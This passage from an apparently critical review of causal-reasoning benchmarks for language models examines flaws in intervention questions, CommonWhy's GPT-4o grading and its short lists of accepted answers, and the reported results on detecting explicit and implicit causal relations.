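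All sixteen models scored between 24% and 34% on the intervention questions. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to models' difficulty with sudden or unusual events. But a 1-billion-parameter model was only eight points behind GPT-4o, and the model that wrote the questions got two thirds of them wrong, which suggests a problem with the questions. The instructions in the paper's appendix tell the question-writing model to write a likely chain and an unlikely one that end in the same event. According to the main text, the final event of one chain is the right answer and the final event of the other is a wrong option. If the finished questions followed both descriptions, some had no single correct answer.

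The labels are correct only if the outcome GPT-4o mini picked as most likely is the true one. People who could see the causal graphs answered 92% of the questions correctly. Because the graphs contain the intended answers, this shows that the questions mostly match their graphs, but not that people without the graphs would choose the same outcomes. The two models the team trained on 8,386 similar questions improved a great deal on the benchmark but much less on a harder part based on detective stories. Some of the larger gain may have come from learning which outcomes GPT-4o mini tends to pick.

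The detective part has 1,254 questions. In a third of them, the key clue is left out and then added back as the intervention, and the model is asked who committed the crime. Most models did much better on these than on the ordinary intervention questions. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the stories.

### Open answers and their judge

An open question gives a model no answers to choose from, but it is harder to mark because no fixed list of right answers would be complete. If the question is why a man broke his toe, for example, he could have dropped a hammer, kicked a door frame or fallen downstairs.

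*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) limits the possible answers by asking about named people, places and events whose relevant facts are in the public database Wikidata. One of its 15,000 questions is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. The accepted answers are that An isn't a South Korean citizen, that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi didn't win the presidency in a public vote.

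Each of the three answers is enough on its own to explain the outcome. None would count as a cause under HeadlineCause's necessity rule, because the other two would still have prevented the vote without it.

GPT-5.1 supplied many of the general rules behind the questions, such as when a visitor needs a visa, and the team kept a rule only if two people judged it valid. A program then filled in names that fit the facts. Two people studied the facts for each question and listed further possible causes, and the team kept those that both had listed. Requiring agreement makes the accepted answers trustworthy but leaves the list short, so a model may lose the point for giving a good reason that only one person thought of.

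GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the accepted ones and decided whether it was equivalent to any of them.

| Model | Less documented names | Better documented names |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% |

Toroghi and colleagues emphasise that every model did worse on the less documented names, but with 7,500 questions in each half, the gaps for o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are small enough to be due to chance. Both halves use the same general rules, so if models failed mainly because they lacked facts about obscure people, the gaps should have been larger. Much of the difficulty must come from connecting the facts with a rule or from how GPT-4o graded the answers.

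The team reports no comparison between GPT-4o's verdicts and people's. This omission matters more because the two highest scorers, o3 and GPT-5.1, come from the same company as the judge. Measures of shared wording can't replace human verdicts, since Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on those measures but was well behind on correctness.

Li and colleagues' test of a judge shows how much the grading notes matter. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers to CORE-100 questions, already knowing the correct grades. With only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. When the notes also described the original requirement, it marked wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to questions from which that requirement had been removed. CommonWhy's notes are its lists of accepted causes, so a cause missing from a list could easily lead to a wrong grade.

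### Causes without causal words

Anuyah and colleagues' January 2026 test of 13 open models returns to the older task of deciding whether a text describes a cause at all. The abstract states that the models did best on explicit relations within one sentence and much worse on implicit ones, but the paper's results show the reverse for relations within a sentence. The best detector, for example, scored 66.0% on implicit relations and 47.7% on explicit ones.

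| Texts | Average detection score, causal word present | Average, no causal word | Models that scored higher without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 22.7% | 32.8% | 12 of 13 |
| Several sentences | 23.2% | 16.3% | 1 of 13 |

Only the explicit set has non-causal examples with misleading causal words, so the comparison within a sentence isn't evidence that implicit relations are easier. In the implicit set, a non-causal example can be as simple as a sentence saying that a patient is in room 302. This difference should also make the implicit set easier when the text runs over several sentences, yet nearly every model did worse on it there. The claim that models struggle to infer a cause across sentences is therefore well supported, but the paper's general claim about implicit relations is not.

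Agreement between annotators averaged a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.758 before Anuyah and colleagues discarded disputed items. They report that people detected 95% of the causal relations. All 13 models scored far lower, and four averaged below 11%.

The lowest scores may partly reflect a tendency to answer "no", which differs between model families. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) report in their survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, that GPT models tend to report causes that aren't there, while Qwen models often don't infer a cause even when the evidence is sufficient. In Anuyah and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 11.9% at detecting a causal link but 41.5%, the second-best result, at picking out the cause and effect from texts that contained one, so it could apparently find many of the causes it hadn't reported.
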